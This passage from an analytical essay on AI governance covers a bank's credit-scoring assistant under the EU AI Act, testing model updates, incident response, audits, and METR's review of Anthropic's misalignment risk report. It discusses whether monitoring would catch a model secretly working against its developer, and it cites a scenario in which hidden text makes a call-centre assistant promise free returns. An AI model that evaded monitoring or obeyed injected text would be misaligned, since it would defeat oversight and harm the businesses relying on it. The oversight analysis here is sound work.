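The main legal duty falls on the vendor, which as provider must ensure that the assistant meets the AI Act's requirements throughout its life, whoever caused a change. The supplier must give the vendor up-to-date documentation of the model, but does not have to test whether the model is suitable for lending. DORA requires the bank to record, test and approve changes to its computer systems, which it cannot do if nobody tells it about them. The contracts should therefore let the vendor stay on a fixed model version and require notice before that version is withdrawn.

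Suppose the vendor runs 1,000 old applications through both versions:

| Applicants | Wrong with old model | Errors corrected | New errors | Wrong with new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular income (200) | 8 (4%) | 1 | 7 | 14 (7%) |
| Everyone else (800) | 12 (1.5%) | 11 | 3 | 4 (0.5%) |
| **All (1,000)** | **20 (2%)** | **12** | **10** | **18 (1.8%)** |

The new model is slightly better overall, so a team that looked only at the total would have approved the update, but the model looks considerably worse for people with irregular income. The evidence for this is not conclusive. Eight results changed in that group, seven for the worse, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time if the update made no difference. The vendor should test more applications from this group before switching.

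The vendor must also decide whether the update is a substantial modification, which would require a new conformity assessment, the formal check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. Changes planned in the original assessment do not count, so the vendor could state there that it will adopt new model versions if they pass specified tests for each group of applicants. It is unclear whether an authority would accept that a vendor "foresaw" a model that did not yet exist, but a plan with strict tests is the vendor's best argument. If the bank substantially modified the assistant, for example by rewriting its instructions, it would become the provider and take over the vendor's duties.

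American medical device law has a more developed version of this idea. The maker of an AI device normally needs new FDA approval for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has let manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. According to the FDA's guidance, the plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop and test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without seeking new approval.

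The FDA reviews the plan before any patient is exposed to a change, whereas the AI Act lets the provider of a credit-scoring system carry out the conformity assessment itself. The provider could therefore write a lenient plan and approve it, and an authority might see the plan only after something had gone wrong.

### Response plans for AI

An ordinary response plan covers how to isolate a server or lock an account. Two guides address what else a security team needs when the affected system is AI.

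*AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) presents recommendations from In-Q-Tel, a non-profit that invests in technology for American intelligence agencies. In-Q-Tel analysed 169 AI incidents reported in the media between 1988 and 2021 and found that 95% involved no attacker. A response plan that begins with a search for an intruder therefore misses many AI failures, although news reports are not a representative sample. Brennen lists nine topics for a response policy. A good ordinary incident response plan already covers most of them, such as who makes decisions, how to sort incidents by urgency, and how to keep a chain of custody. Procedures for reproducing an incident need the most rethinking, because replays are unreliable.

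The most useful recommendation is to write a short-term containment plan before deployment. Finding out why an AI system failed can take weeks, and the plan specifies what to do with the system in the meantime. If the bank took the assistant out of service, employees would have to assess all 10,000 applications a month. At fifteen minutes each, that is 2,500 hours, or about 16 people working full time. If the fault is that the assistant refuses too many people, the bank could let its acceptances stand and have employees assess only the 3,000 applications it would refuse, which would take about five people. Unless the bank works this out beforehand and can find those five people, it will be tempted to leave the assistant running.

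The guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI Japan) develops the same idea of partial containment. It sorts AI systems by whether an organisation can observe what they are doing and control them when something goes wrong:

| | Controllable | Uncontrollable |
|---|---|---|
| **Observable** | Ideal | Limited control |
| **Unobservable** | Limited observation | Unmanaged |

The bank is in the state of limited observation because it can switch the assistant off but cannot see which part failed. It may therefore stop far more than necessary. AISI Japan recommends building systems so that a team can disconnect one data source, stop one agent function or switch to another model while the rest keeps running. Operations teams are familiar with stopping a single component of a service in this way. When harmful training data has caused the problem, the team may also have to remove the data and retrain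 the model, which has no equivalent in an ordinary response plan.

The Japanese guide is meant to extend NIST's incident response guide, though it attributes the four-phase cycle to the latest revision of that guide, which dropped it. Its long-term proposal is less convincing. An "AI as an Incident Judge" would infer the cause of an incident, choose the smallest effective containment and learn from the result. The guide supports this with invented scenarios rather than trials. In one, hidden text makes a call centre's assistant promise free returns to everyone, and the ideal system repairs the damage without disrupting the service. Such a judge could misidentify the cause. The bank would do better to start with a switch for each component and a named employee authorised to use it.

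### What an audit can establish

Audits differ greatly in what they prove. Take the bank's rule that an employee must review every refusal the assistant recommends:

| Question | Typical audit | What it could find at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Does a process exist? | ISO/IEC 42001 certification; the AI Act's quality management system | A written procedure, a responsible manager and training records |
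| Did the control operate over a period? | SOC 2 Type II | An employee confirmed every refusal in the sample |
| Would it catch the failure that matters? | A test with planted errors | Employees overturned 10 of 50 wrong refusals |

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. It requires policies, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits, among other things. Certifiers check records to see whether the organisation follows its own procedures, but the certificate covers the management of AI, not the accuracy of any product. The AI Act similarly requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, with documented procedures for testing, handling changes, monitoring and reporting incidents. These requirements are useful, since a vendor without a procedure for model updates will probably handle them badly, but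 even a vendor with excellent procedures can supply an assistant that discriminates.

SOC 2 is a type of report that American accountants developed for companies that handle other firms' data. A Type I report covers whether controls are suitably designed on a given date. For a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether the controls operated over a period, often six to twelve months, usually by examining a sample. If the bank's employees skipped the review for 5% of refusals and the auditor examined 25, the chance of finding no skipped review would be 0.95²⁵, or about 28%. A larger sample would reduce that risk, but it would not show whether employees reviewed the refusals carefully. Employee 117 confirmed the refusal of 14 March, so an auditor would record that the control had operated, however careless the review was.

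To find out whether the review works, somebody has to give employees wrong recommendations and count how many they notice. The bank could mix 50 invented applications, each with a mistaken refusal, into the normal workload. If employees overturned only 10, the review would catch about 20% of such errors, with a plausible range of 11% to 33%. Security teams run a similar test when they hire people to attack their network. This is the only one of the three audits that would have exposed the weakness, although it shows how employees respond to just the kinds of error that its designers thought of.

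### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Developers of the most advanced models also face the harder question of whether their safeguards would stop a model that was working against them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment is low. Anthropic considers it unlikely that the models have strong hidden abilities, and very unlikely that they have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. If they did have such misalignment, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that safeguards such as monitoring would prevent a catastrophe.

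Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR, which had investigated OpenAI's agents that summer, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July 2026, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

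The agreement is therefore less reassuring than it sounds. If the models are safe mainly because they cannot yet do enough damage, the argument for their safety weakens as models become more capable. The bank would be in a similar position if an auditor found its loan losses acceptable only because the assistant was still handling small loans.

Jurkovic and colleagues also call their review relatively lightweight, because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They examined whether the company's evidence supported its conclusion, but did not plant misbehaviour to test whether the monitors would catch it. METR (2026) covers a more direct check, in which an outside tester examined whether Anthropic's monitoring works in practice and found weaknesses. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the October review but did neither.

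METR got much wider access for its work on a different risk, that AI will speed up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk was low in July but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Readers therefore have to take much of the deeper review on trust, though they can check the reasoning of the lightweight one.

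*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. The essay argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR. It also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give embedded evaluators access similar to an employee's and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, although a bank cannot send its supervisors away.

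The criticism of METR's position is sound, but METR's published findings do not suggest that it defers to Anthropic. METR (2026) had already found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected the company to revise the public version. An organisation that wanted to please Anthropic would be unlikely to write that, or to cast doubt on the company's monitoring in October. However, these reviews depend on Anthropic continuing to invite its critics to carry them out.

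### Who is responsible for the risk

An audit achieves little if nobody inside the company has to act on it. The EU Code of Practice therefore asks developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assign four roles for systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm from such models:

| Role | Task | Typical holder |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervise how the company assesses and reduces risk | A committee of the board |
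| Ownership | Manage the risks from the company's models | The head of research or product |
| Support and monitoring | Help the owners and check on them | A chief risk officer who does not run the core business |
| Assurance | Tell the board whether the arrangements are adequate | The head of internal audit, with outside experts where appropriate |

Banks have long divided responsibility this way, so that the people who profit from taking a risk don't also judge whether it is acceptable. A head of product who wants to release a model should not also be the person who tells the board that the model's monitoring works.

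The Code also asks developers to give these people enough staff, money and information, but an outsider can check an organisation chart much more easily than a chief risk officer's power to delay a release. OpenAI had already signed the Code when its on-call staff advised on 27 June 2026 that a test need not stop. A board member may have been responsible for overseeing that risk, but the staff responding to the alarm needed to know when they had to stop the test. The developer could check whether they know by staging a false alarm at night and timing how long they take to stop the run.
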